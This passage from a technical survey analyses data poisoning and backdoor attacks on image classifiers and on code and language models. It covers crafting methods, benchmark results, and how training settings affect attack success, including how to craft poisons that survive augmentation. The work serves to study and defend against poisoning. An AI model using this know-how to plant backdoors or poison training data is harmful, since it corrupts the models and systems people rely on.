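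$$\min_{\{c_j\},\{x^{(j)}\}}\ \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\big\|f(x^t)-\sum_{j}c_j f(x^{(j)})\big\|_2^2}{\|f(x^t)\|_2^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_j\ge 0,\ \ \sum_j c_j=1$$

As in feature collision, the retrained model then tends to classify the target as the base class, along with the poisons. This test used five poisons, and the victim retrained only the last layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on 500 images.

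The other two attacks are backdoors. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker perturbs base images to make them hard to classify by their content, then adds a small patch so that the network learns the patch instead. The victim trained a narrow residual network from scratch with 500 poisons. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker crafts poisons whose features match those of patched images, without putting the patch in the training data. The test used 800 poisons, and the victim retrained the last layer of another AlexNet variant.

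In these settings, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials, convex polytope in 88%, the clean-label backdoor in 86% and the hidden-trigger backdoor in 69%. The feature collision rate is well above the roughly 60% that Shafahi and colleagues reported with about 50 poisons, so even a careful reconstruction did not reproduce the original result exactly.

### Adding normalization and augmentation

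None of the four baselines used data augmentation, and feature collision and convex polytope had been tested only on victims pretrained with Adam. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore retrained the networks with random crops, horizontal flips and normalization, which rescales each colour channel to a standard range. They used Adam for those two attacks and SGD for all four.

| Attack | Original settings | Normalization and augmentation, Adam | Normalization and augmentation, SGD |
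|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 42% | 51% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 37% | 12% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | not run | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | not run | 11% |

Every attack lost at least 41 percentage points under SGD. The standard errors are 5 points or less, so the drops are too large to be due to chance.

Convex polytope's success rate under SGD is uncertain because the main text gives 19.09% and the appendix table gives 12%. The two numbers may come from different batches of experiments, since 19.09% is impossible with exactly 100 trials but matches 21 successes in 110. The attack lost most of its success at either rate.

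Percentage points also make the attacks look more different than they may be. In the normal model of the margin from the previous section, feature collision's fall from 92% to 51% corresponds to a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations, and the hidden-trigger backdoor's fall from 69% to 11% to about 1.7. The losses of 41 and 58 points suggest a larger gap. (The standard deviation here covers differences between targets as well as between runs, so these are rough conversions.)

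### Why the drops have no single cause

The reruns of feature collision and the clean-label backdoor added normalization and augmentation together, so there is no poisoning result for normalization alone. Normalization probably had the smaller effect, since it raised test accuracy on the AlexNet variant only from 73.96% to 74.45%. For the hidden-trigger backdoor, the baseline already used normalization and SGD. The rerun added only augmentation, and attack success fell from 69% to 11%. Random crops and flips can distort the attacker's fine perturbations, which would explain part of such a drop.

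Retraining with augmentation and SGD also raised test accuracy, from 74% to 86% for the AlexNet variant used for feature collision, from 77% to 84% for the hidden-trigger network, and from 87% to 95% for ResNet-18. A more accurate network may place a typical target further inside its correct class, which would make the attack harder even if augmentation did nothing to the poisons. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing victims of similar accuracy trained with and without augmentation.

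Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam, but their figures support this for only one of the two attacks they tested with both optimizers. With normalization and augmentation, replacing Adam with SGD lowered convex polytope's success from 37% to 12%. Feature collision's success rose from 42% to 51%, a difference small enough to be chance. It is unclear which victims the Adam figure for convex polytope describes, because the list of trained networks contains no ResNet-18 trained with Adam. The swap also changed the learning rate. For the AlexNet variant, the Adam runs started at 0.001 and halved the rate six times, while the SGD runs started at 0.01 and divided it by ten twice.

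In the three baselines that start from pretrained networks, the attacker crafted poisons on the same network that the victim went on to train. The reruns changed the pretraining settings but appear to have kept this arrangement. The drops in attack success therefore show that networks trained with ordinary settings are harder to poison, even for an attacker who has a copy of them. They do not measure the effect of guessing the victim's training recipe wrongly, which could reduce the attacker's success further.

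Factors other than the training recipe also affected attack success. With the recipe unchanged, limiting perturbations to 8 per pixel cut the success rate of feature collision to 7% and that of the clean-label backdoor to 10%. Moving feature collision from AlexNet to ResNet-18 cut its success rate to 4%, a larger drop than any recipe change caused. Increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images, with the share of poisons held at 1%, lowered convex polytope's success rate from 100% to 26% but raised the clean-label backdoor's from 6% to 92%.

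Changing the pair of classes had less effect than Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest. They write that success depends heavily on the pair, and they criticize earlier papers for testing only one. But on the pairs from those papers, feature collision scored 80% and convex polytope 83%, somewhat below their averages on random pairs, so the original choice of classes had not inflated these two results.

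### A common test for old and new attacks

Because the original setups differed, Schwarzschild and colleagues also built a benchmark that tests every attack under the same conditions. In its from-scratch version, the attacker may alter 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by up to 8 per pixel, and crafts the poisons on a ResNet-18. The victim trains a new network for 200 epochs with SGD, normalization, augmentation and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and drops twice. The benchmark assigns targets and base images at random with a set seed, so every attack gets the same ones. It runs 100 trials on each of ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11.

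The four older attacks succeeded in 0.7% to 2.7% of trials, or between two and eight times in 300. This is close to the rate expected without any attack. A network with 95% accuracy mislabels 5% of test images, and if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would give a random image one particular wrong label about 0.6% of the time. Bullseye polytope, a later version of convex polytope that places the target near the centre of the poisons, succeeded in only 2.3% of trials. Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching attack succeeded in 26%.

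Training from scratch is a harsh test of feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor, because they were designed for victims that start from pretrained networks. The benchmark also tests that case. The victim keeps a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. When the attacker had full knowledge of the pretrained network, bullseye polytope succeeded in 85% of trials. The main table gives 22% for feature collision and 33% for convex polytope, while the appendix gives 16% and 24%. On networks the attacker had not seen, no attack succeeded in more than 10% of trials.

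The study found that poisoning attacks are highly sensitive to the test setup and that many pose no practical threat, though some newer ones are concerning. Geiping and colleagues had already responded to a 2020 version of the benchmark by running gradient matching on it. They measured success rates of 45% on ResNet-18, 36% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11, averaging 29.7%. Schwarzschild and colleagues got the same results for ResNet-18 and VGG11 but 25% for MobileNetV2, a difference that could be due to chance. When Geiping and colleagues crafted the poisons on six networks, two of each architecture, the average rose to 40.7%.

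These results contradict the claim that poisoning fails under ordinary training, since the victims used augmentation, SGD and learning rate drops. But they don't refute the claim that poisoning is sensitive to the setup. A strong attack still works after the setup changes, but its success rate can change a great deal. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of ResNet-18 runs in the paper that introduced it, which allowed perturbations of up to 16 per pixel, and half as often in the benchmark, where the limit was 8.

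No attack was best in every setting. With victims trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%. Each attack had only 25 trials, so the order could easily be reversed.

### Running the benchmark again

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark's hyperparameters and evaluation protocol in *SAGE*, a study of a new defence, and ran 20 trials per setting. Against undefended ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded in 75% of trials with perturbations of up to 8, 95% with 16 and 100% with 22. The 75% figure is 30 points above the 45% that both earlier groups measured. Twenty trials give a standard error of about 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The cause may be a difference in crafting or training that the written protocol does not specify.

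For victims that start from a pretrained network, Han and colleagues measured success rates of 95% to 100% for bullseye polytope and 15% to 35% for feature collision. This ranking matches the original benchmark's, but they used 500 poisons rather than 25, and their victims were about 95% accurate, compared with about 80% for the benchmark's.

The choice of targets can also change the average success rate by tens of percentage points. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to push each of the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set towards each of the nine wrong classes. They trained eight newly initialized victims for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 79%. All eight victims gave the attacker's label in 59% of combinations, and three or fewer did in 17%. Differences between combinations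 must account for at least about 30% of the variance in single outcomes, by the variance formula in the previous section and after allowing for the noise of eight runs per combination.

Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets would resist poisoning. They trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs and scored each test image by how often it was labeled correctly, averaged over all networks and epochs. The 50 airplane images with the highest scores were misclassified as the attacker intended in 47% of attacks, compared with 94% for the 50 with the lowest scores. Some of the low-scoring images needed little or no poisoning because clean networks already gave them the attacker's label.

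This gives some support to the accuracy explanation for the drops in the 2021 study. If images that networks classify consistently are harder to poison, then a training recipe that leads networks to classify more images consistently should protect more of them. The evidence is indirect because it doesn't test the same image under different recipes. The relationship was also weak outside the extremes. In a random sample of 200 airplanes, the correlation between an image's score and the attack's success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, although it was −0.51 for bullseye polytope.

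### Whether later benchmarks found the same sensitivity

In response to the 2021 study, most later benchmarks standardized the training recipe, which makes attacks easier to compare but does not measure the recipe's effect. Han and colleagues trained every victim in their backdoor experiments with one recipe so that differences would reflect only the attack and defence. Tajalli and colleagues did likewise in their October 2026 comparison, training all models with SGD for 200 epochs and changing only the batch size between datasets. Several backdoors had low success on ViT-Small, a small vision transformer, but because every architecture was trained with the same recipe, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the architecture itself or a recipe that suited it poorly.

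*SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of backdoor triggers, used Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 for 20 epochs. The one exception was a VGG network on TinyImageNet, which was trained with SGD because it reached about 72% accuracy that way and only about 37% with Adam. This network would have been a poor test of how the optimizer affects a backdoor, because its accuracy with Adam was so low. *BackdoorBench* (2024) offers downloadable models sorted by dataset, architecture, attack, defence and poisoning ratio, with no choice of optimizer or training length. The experiments in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) also fix the random seed, so they cover a single set of random draws.

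The success of defences also depends on the setup. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, ran 122,236 experiments with 16 methods for removing backdoors from trained models, varying the attack, dataset, architecture and poisoning ratio. Performance differed considerably between settings, and most newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones. As with the attacks, a method's success in its original setting did not reliably predict its success in others.

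The closest later counterpart to the 2021 experiments is *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned three language models for code (CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART) to write short descriptions of Java functions. Each poisoned example contained a trigger, such as a line of code that never runs, and a description chosen by the attacker. The researchers changed one factor at a time from a default of 10,000 training examples, ten epochs and a batch size of 1.

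With ten poisoned examples (0.1% of the data), the average success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at a batch size of 32. Training length also mattered, but longer training did not consistently raise or lower success. With five poisoned examples, one type of trigger worked over 90% of the time on CodeT5+ after four epochs but only about 25% of the time after ten. Training length made little difference when 5% of the data was poisoned, with success already above 99% after one epoch. These results are consistent with training settings mainly affecting attacks that are close to failing.

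The batch size result has a confound similar to the one in the image experiments. A victim that keeps ten epochs but raises the batch size to 32 takes about 3,000 training steps instead of 100,000. PLBART learned its ordinary task badly at this batch size, and its score for description quality fell from about 18 to 2.7. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ stayed above 17, compared with about 19 at the default batch size, so they lost much more of the backdoor than of their general quality. The lower attack success rate came with a slightly worse model here, not a better one as in the 2021 experiments.

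Wang and colleagues also confirmed that the share of poisoned data is a poor measure of the attacker's budget. When they poisoned 0.01% of the training data, their backdoors never worked on models trained on 10,000 examples, which included one poisoned example, but did work on two of the models trained on 200,000, which included 20.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found less sensitivity to training settings in an experiment on larger models. The researchers continued training several checkpoints of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, first with the same low learning rate for all of them and then with the rate each had used in its original training. The backdoor reached a high success rate after roughly the same number of poisoned batches in both cases, though its progress was noisier at an early checkpoint with a larger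 learning rate. The experiment used three seeds, and its poisoned batches contained only poisoned examples, a dose so concentrated that a marginal result was unlikely.

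## Optimizer, learning rate, batch size and regularization

The 2021 reruns changed several settings at once, so they could not show which one had weakened the attacks. All the settings in this section affect how each minibatch updates the victim's weights. A short calculation shows when such an update also lowers the attacker's loss.

### When a training step helps the attacker

Write $a=\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)$ for the gradient of the attacker's loss at the victim's current weights and $g=\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_k)$ for the gradient of the victim's own loss on the poisoned data. Let $\gamma$ be the angle between them. Suppose also that the attacker's loss is smooth with constant $M$, meaning that when the weights move a distance $\delta$, its gradient changes by at most $M\delta$. A standard result called the descent lemma then limits how high the loss can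 be after a move $v$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k+v)\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)+\langle a,v\rangle+\frac{M}{2}\|v\|^2$$

A victim that uses plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ moves by $v=-\alpha g$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1})\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)-\alpha\,\|a\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma+\frac{\alpha^2M}{2}\|g\|^2$$

The middle term is the attacker's gain from alignment, and the last term is the most that curvature can take back. The gain outweighs the loss whenever

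$$\alpha M<2\cos\gamma\,\frac{\|a\|}{\|g\|}$$

For example, if the smoothness constant is 10, the cosine is 0.1 and the attacker's gradient is five times as long as the training gradient, the condition holds for any learning rate below 0.1. The guaranteed decrease is largest at half that value, 0.05, and falls to zero as the learning rate approaches 0 or 0.1.

Geiping and colleagues' proposition inverts this ratio, putting the training gradient on top. This appears to be a slip, because their proof arrives at the ratio given here. The proof also omits the factor of one half in the descent lemma, which makes the limit twice as strict as necessary (0.05 in the example) but still valid. The inverted ratio is a more serious error, because it would put the limit at 0.002 and reverse the trend over training. As a network fits its training data, $g$ gets shorter. The correct condition then becomes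 easier to meet, as long as the attacker's gradient does not shrink as fast, whereas the printed one becomes harder.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the attacker's loss to fall at every step. $M$ describes the worst curvature anywhere, and the loss may be much flatter along the victim's path, in which case larger steps also lower it. The target can still end up misclassified after a run in which the attacker's loss rose on many steps. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success, because the loss can fall at every step and still be too high when training stops. Geiping and colleagues also conclude that the attacker's gradient tends to zero if the alignment lasts. This also requires a learning rate that does not decay too fast, because a victim whose steps become tiny can stop where the gradient is still far from zero.

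Nobody knows $M$ for a real network, so to evaluate the bound during training, Geiping and colleagues replaced $\alpha M$ with 1, arguing that gradient descent converges only below that value. This is a rough approximation, because the argument concerns the smoothness of the training loss, not the attacker's loss, and even for the training loss the lemma guarantees progress for values up to 2. With a value of 1 and a cosine of 0.1, the attacker's gradient would have to be more than five times as long as the training gradient to satisfy the bound.

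### Momentum, Adam, batch size and weight decay

Few victims use plain gradient descent. The same derivation works for any optimizer if $g$ is replaced by the direction $d$ in which the weights really move:

$$\alpha M<2\,\frac{\langle a,d\rangle}{\|d\|^2}$$

With momentum, $d$ is a decaying sum of past gradients. At the common setting of 0.9, a constant gradient builds up to ten times its own length, so the limit in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Momentum also combines the effects of poisons that appear in neighbouring minibatches.

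Adam changes the direction of the update as well as its length. It divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size, so when gradients are steady, every coordinate moves by about the same amount. Suppose a network has two weights, the training gradient is $(1,\,0.1)$ and the attacker's gradient is $(1,\,-2)$. Their inner product is 0.8, so a small SGD step lowers the attacker's loss. Adam rescales the training gradient to roughly $(1,\,1)$, whose inner product with the attacker's gradient is −1, so a small Adam step raises the attacker's loss. With other gradients, Adam can lower the attacker's loss where SGD raises it. Poisons crafted to align raw gradients may therefore work better or worse under Adam, which fits the mixed results in the 2021 reruns.

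Batch size has two effects. If the gradients $g_i$ of the $N$ training examples changed little during an epoch, the total movement over that epoch with batch size $B$ would be

$$\sum_k\frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{i\in B_k}g_i=\frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i$$

Doubling the batch size while keeping the learning rate and the number of epochs therefore halves the movement, for poisons and clean examples alike. This effect confounds Wang and colleagues' batch size test, and a victim can cancel it by doubling the learning rate. The batch size also determines how evenly the poisons are spread over steps. With 1% of the data poisoned, about 72% of minibatches of 32 contain no poison, compared with 28% at a batch size of 128 and under 1% at 512. With small batches, poisons affect a smaller share of the steps, but each poison has a stronger effect on the step it appears in.

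Weight decay adds a multiple of the weights to $d$. It can weaken an attack if the network needs large weights to fit a few unusual examples, but it may do little against poisons that the network fits easily.

### The same poisons under changed settings

The calculation shows that each setting could matter, but not how much. Huang and colleagues measured this in 2020 by crafting poisons under one training setup and training victims under others. They again perturbed 500 dog images, but targeted ten different bird images, with one set of poisons for each. The surrogates had a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 125 and no regularization. The victims had the same six-layer architecture but a different learning rate, batch size or regularizer. For each change, they trained 30 victims per bird.

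They describe the poisons as quite robust overall. Large changes in learning rate or batch size caused "some, but not substantial" loss of success, as did data augmentation. They also tested weight decay, but do not list it among the changes that reduced success.

The design suits the question because every recipe faced the same poisons and targets, so differences between birds cancel out of the comparison. With 300 victims per setting, randomness in training adds a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points to each average. The attack also worked on most victims but not all, a range in which success is sensitive to small shifts in the margin. The modest drop in success therefore means the settings moved the margins only a little. The sample is still narrow, with ten birds and one pair of classes.

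Crafting the poisons with many surrogates at different stages of training may explain some of this robustness. Even the unchanged recipe differed from the crafting conditions. Victim training ran for 200 epochs, with the learning rate cut tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150, so half of it used learning rates that the attacker had not simulated. The four older attacks in the 2021 reruns, by contrast, had much less variety in their crafting.

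### Nine combinations of optimizer and schedule

*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compares optimizers more broadly, using availability attacks. It tests six ways of altering every image in CIFAR-10 so that a network trained on the result does badly on clean images. The paper's own method adds to each image a faint pattern in which every pixel value is a fixed weighted sum of eight neighbouring values. The weights differ between classes, so a network can reduce its training loss by recognizing the pattern and ignoring the picture.

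Two of the other methods compute perturbations on a surrogate model. Error-maximizing noise raises the surrogate's loss, while error-minimizing noise lowers it so that little is left to learn. The remaining three methods add the same random pattern to every image of a class. Depending on the method, the pattern is 4 coloured patches, 16 coloured patches or pixel noise.

The researchers trained 18-layer networks with plain SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam, each with three learning rate schedules: a smooth cosine decay, one tenfold drop at epoch 50, and drops at epochs 50 and 75. The usual setup is SGD with momentum and one drop. The table gives test accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. A network trained on clean data reached 93.6%, and guessing would give 10%.

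| Attack | Usual recipe | Usual recipe, perturbations half as large | Mean over nine combinations | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 11.75 | 14.28 | 12.23 | 1.22 |
| Error-maximizing | 16.84 | 25.04 | 16.60 | 2.80 |
| 16 patches | 15.75 | 47.35 | 18.73 | 5.52 |
| Error-minimizing | 26.94 | 48.07 | 22.96 | 7.16 |
| 4 patches | 20.75 | 57.48 | 22.89 | 7.60 |
| Pixel noise | 18.45 | 93.76 | 33.39 | 31.24 |

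The choice of optimizer and schedule hardly affected the autoregressive attack, but it affected error-minimizing noise about six times as much. The results for pixel noise vary so widely that it must have failed almost completely under some combinations. For example, seven results near 17% and two near 90% would produce roughly the mean and spread in the table. Testing only the usual recipe would have missed these failures, because pixel noise looks about as strong as the other attacks under that recipe.

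The attacks with the widest spread also tended to lose the most when the researchers halved the size of the perturbations. Ranking the six attacks by either measure gives the same order, except that error-minimizing noise and the 16-patch pattern change places. Pixel noise stopped working after the halving, whereas the autoregressive attack lost only 2.5 points. This fits the earlier argument that a change of recipe does most damage to attacks already close to failing, which may explain why the attacks differ. The autoregressive attack is also just above the 10% floor, so its results have little room to vary.

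Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do not define the ± figures, which are presumably standard deviations over the nine combinations. They do not mention repeating any combination with new seeds, so some of the spread may be random variation between runs. The test compares ways of lowering the learning rate over time, not different starting values.

These results are weak evidence about targeted poisoning. When every training image is perturbed, every minibatch consists entirely of poisons, and any optimizer has to learn from them. In a targeted attack that alters 1% of the images, the poisons' gradients compete with those from the other 99%.

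### Regularizers and backdoors

In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested backdoors under training without extra regularization and under four methods that constrain a network's hidden features or raw scores. They fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer network on photographs of five kinds of flower. About 2% of the training images carried a black square and the attacker's label. They ran each method 50 times, ten for each choice of label, and kept all other settings the same.

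Without extra regularization, the backdoor succeeded on 82% of triggered images on average. This fell to 51% with soft nearest neighbors loss, which adds a term to the training loss based on how close each image's hidden features are to those of its own class and of other classes. The success rate fell less with contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, and with logit squeezing, which penalizes large raw output scores. Manifold mixup, which trains on blends of two images' hidden features, did not lower it. Truong and colleagues conclude that regularization usually weakens backdoors but can have no effect or strengthen them slightly.

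Individual runs ranged widely around the 51% average. Success varied considerably more between runs with soft nearest neighbors loss than with the other methods, so a victim that trained once could not count on the average reduction. Each run also poisoned a new random sample of images, so the variation reflects the choice of images as well as the randomness in the victim's training.

Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, so worse models don't fully explain the weaker backdoors. None of the four methods is ordinary weight decay, which Truong and colleagues left to future work. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested how the choice of optimizer affects backdoors. They used Adam throughout, with a learning rate of 0.00001.

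### Clipping and adding noise to gradients

A victim can also limit how much any single example contributes to a step. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested this with differentially private SGD, a training method designed to keep models from revealing individual training examples. It shortens every example's gradient to a maximum length $C$, the clipping norm, and adds random noise:

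$$d=\frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i\in B_k}g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right]$$

The noise multiplier $\sigma$ controls the amount of noise. The researchers chose both values for their effect on poisoning, not to achieve a meaningful privacy guarantee.

Clipping makes sense as a defence because poisons tend to have unusually large gradients. The gap between poison and clean gradients is greatest when a victim retrains a model that already fits the clean data, because the clean examples then produce small gradients. In one retraining experiment, the attack succeeded under ordinary SGD, where the poison's gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as a clean example's, and failed with clipping and noise, where it was only 1.1 times as long.

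The main test used feature collision with a single poison against models that the victim retrained for 50 epochs. Hong and colleagues counted a target as hit if any of up to 100 candidate poisons, each tried on its own, changed the target's predicted label at any epoch. Their success rates are therefore higher than the chance that a given poison works in one finished run. On a linear model of shopping records, strict clipping cut success from 46.6% to 9.3%. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, it cut success from 50% to 21%, but the model also lost 48% of its accuracy relative to normal training. Combining clipping with noise also cut success to 21%, with a 15% loss of accuracy.

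Strict clipping also slows training. With a clipping norm of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.02, each update to the CIFAR-10 network had a length of at most 0.002. A victim trained for the same number of epochs therefore makes much less progress, which may explain some of the protection on CIFAR-10. Comparing clipped and unclipped victims of equal accuracy would separate the effect of slower training from any direct effect of clipping on the poison.

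Clipping did much less against an attacker who could add more poisons. On the shopping records, this attacker succeeded against at least 94% of targets at every clipping norm. The strictest useful setting raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.1 to 5.4 and reduced accuracy by only about 1%. Clipping limited each poison's influence, but several poisons pushing the model in the same direction could still add up. Adding enough noise to disrupt them cut the attack's success to 7% and raised the average number needed to 27.5, but it also reduced the model's accuracy by 75%. Geiping and colleagues found a similar trade-off for gradient alignment on an 18-layer network, where getting the attack's success below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points.

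The effects of earlier training settings can persist after retraining. When the victim trained the linear model with clipping and noise and then retrained it with ordinary Adam, a single poison succeeded against 17% of targets. The rate was about the same (18%) when the victim used clipping and noise only for retraining, and 47% when the victim never used them. When the attacker could use more poisons, the earlier clipping and noise no longer prevented success, but they raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.8 to 3.5. An attacker who knows only the retraining settings can therefore misjudge the chance of success, even on a linear model.

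The effect of clipping on attacks meant to lower overall accuracy depended on the poisons. Hong and colleagues trained a linear model to tell dresses from coats and added poisons equal to 40% of the clean data. When the poisons were ordinary images with flipped labels, clipping cut the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, and one setting increased the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. That attack used thousands of identical poisons, so their combined influence stayed large even though clipping limited each one.

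### When the victim tunes its settings on poisoned data

So far we have assumed that the victim fixes the recipe before seeing the data. But many victims try several settings and keep those that perform best, so the poisons can influence the recipe. In the earlier notation, the final weights are then $A_{r(D_\Delta)}(D_\Delta,s)$, where the recipe $r$ depends on the poisoned dataset.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied this for the strength of regularization. They considered an attacker who wants to raise the overall error and a victim who holds a small validation set of trusted examples. The victim chooses the strength $\lambda$ to minimize the loss on the trusted set, while the attacker chooses poisons $D_p$ to maximize it:

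$$\min_{\lambda}\ \max_{D_p}\ \mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{val}},\theta^\star\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^\star\in\arg\min_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{train}}\cup D_p,\theta\big)+\frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2\Big]$$

The last term penalizes large weights, much as weight decay does. The attacker knows everything, including the trusted examples and the way the victim tunes $\lambda$. Solving the problem exactly is infeasible, so the researchers alternated between small gradient steps on the poisons and on $\lambda$, differentiating through the victim's training each time.

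The main experiments used linear classifiers on pairs of classes from three image datasets, with 5,000 training examples and 500 or 1,000 trusted ones. Up to 35% of the training examples were poisons. The weights always started at zero and every step used the whole training set, so training had none of the random initialization or batch sampling that affects deep networks. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

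The attack sharply raised test error when the model had no regularization or when the regularization strength had been chosen beforehand on clean data. A very large fixed strength limited the damage but reduced accuracy when there was no attack. Tuning the strength on the trusted set produced a model about as accurate on clean data as an unregularized one and nearly as robust to a strong attack as the heavily regularized one. As the share of poisons grew, tuning led to stronger regularization, until the strength levelled off.

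In a small example with 16 points per class, the researchers moved a single poisoning point around the plane and recomputed the best $\lambda$ at each position. The best $\lambda$ was highest where the point could shift the boundary between the classes most. Regularization limits how far one point can move that boundary, so it helps the victim most where the poisoning point is most dangerous.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that earlier studies were too pessimistic about regularization because they kept its strength constant regardless of the number of poisons. In their own comparison, the attacker crafted new poisons for each way of choosing $\lambda$, so the protection did not depend on the attacker expecting different settings. They also tested small neural networks with two hidden layers. The attack affected the later layers most, and using separate regularization strengths for different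 layers could help.

A larger trusted set did not always help the victim, because the attacker could use it too. The tuned model had a lower test error with the smaller trusted set on two of the datasets, and with the larger one on CIFAR-10. All versions still did better than no regularization.

The benefit of tuning depends on keeping poisons out of the validation data. In ordinary cross-validation, the victim repeatedly splits one dataset into training and validation parts, so poisons end up in both. Settings that fit the poisons well can then score well, and the victim can no longer trust the validation score to measure the damage.

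Even clean validation data may not help against targeted poisoning or backdoors. These attacks leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, so a victim that tunes for that accuracy will tend to choose the same settings it would have chosen without an attack, whether or not they make the attack succeed.

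## Data augmentation

The settings in the previous section change how the victim learns from each minibatch. Augmentation changes the minibatch itself, including the poisons. At every step the victim draws a random transformation $T$ for each image, so it never trains directly on the files the attacker supplied. The inner problem becomes

$$\theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(T(x_i+\Delta_i),\theta),y_i\big)\Big]$$

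The most common transformations, random crops and flips, keep each image's label. Mixing methods, such as mixup and CutMix, combine two training images and their labels. Adversarial augmentation makes several altered versions of each image and trains on the one the network currently gets most wrong.

### Two ways to weaken a poison

Augmentation can distort the pattern the attacker crafted. When Geiping and colleagues tested gradient alignment on CIFAR-10, their victims flipped half of the images and shifted each one by up to four pixels in every direction. With 81 possible shifts and the option of a flip, each image has 162 versions. A poison reaches the network exactly as crafted about once in 162 uses, and over 40 epochs, 78% of poisons never do. A shifted perturbation can still work because convolutional networks respond to a pattern similarly wherever it appears, but the attacker optimized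 it for only one position.

Augmentation also changes what the network learns from each example. A network that sees many versions of an image can't rely on details present in only one of them. It may also classify typical images, including the target, more securely. Either effect would weaken an attack even if augmentation left every poison intact.

Two experiments could separate these explanations. In the first, the victim would transform each poison once, save the result and train without further augmentation, so any loss of success would come from distortion. In the second, the victim would augment only the clean images, so any loss would come from what the network learned. Researchers have mostly used a less direct test, in which the attacker crafts poisons to withstand augmentation such as random shifts. If these poisons succeed against the same victims, distortion was probably the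 main obstacle, because those victims still learn from augmented data.

### Crafting through random transformations

Geiping and colleagues ran this test on an 18-layer network, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and perturbations of up to 16 per pixel. Each success rate is an average over ten poisoning cases, with eight victims per case.

| Surrogates | Attacker crafts through augmentation | Victim augments | Success |
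|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 100% |
| 1 | No | Yes | 32.5% |
| 8 | No | No (as printed) | 78.75% |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 91.25% |

When only the victim used augmentation, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker also crafted the poisons through random augmentations, most of the lost success returned. The 2021 reruns left open whether augmentation protected victims by making them more accurate. Here, augmented victims were still easy to poison with suitably crafted images, so higher accuracy cannot explain most of the drop. The result suggests that augmentation protects victims by distorting the poisons, although crafting through random augmentations may also make poisons less specialized to one surrogate. Testing the same poisons on victims that don't augment would help measure that benefit.

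Success also varied widely between targets. The average of 32.5% has a standard error of 12 points over ten cases, which implies that about two thirds of the variance in individual outcomes lay between cases. Victims probably still misclassified some targets in most runs and others in hardly any.

The eight-surrogate row appears to contain a mistake. Both the 2020 and 2021 versions of the table list its victims as trained without augmentation. But the caption and text use the row as evidence that crafting poisons through augmentation gives about as much robustness as using a large set of surrogates, and that comparison makes sense only if the victims augmented their data. As printed, eight surrogates did worse than one against the same unaugmented victims, 78.75% against 100%. Chance could produce this gap, since the standard error is nearly 12 points, but a misprint is more likely. If the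 victims did augment, the extra surrogates raised success from 32.5% to 78.75%.

To craft poisons that survive augmentation, the attacker minimizes the average alignment loss over random transformations:

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathcal{B}_T(\Delta,\theta)\big]$$

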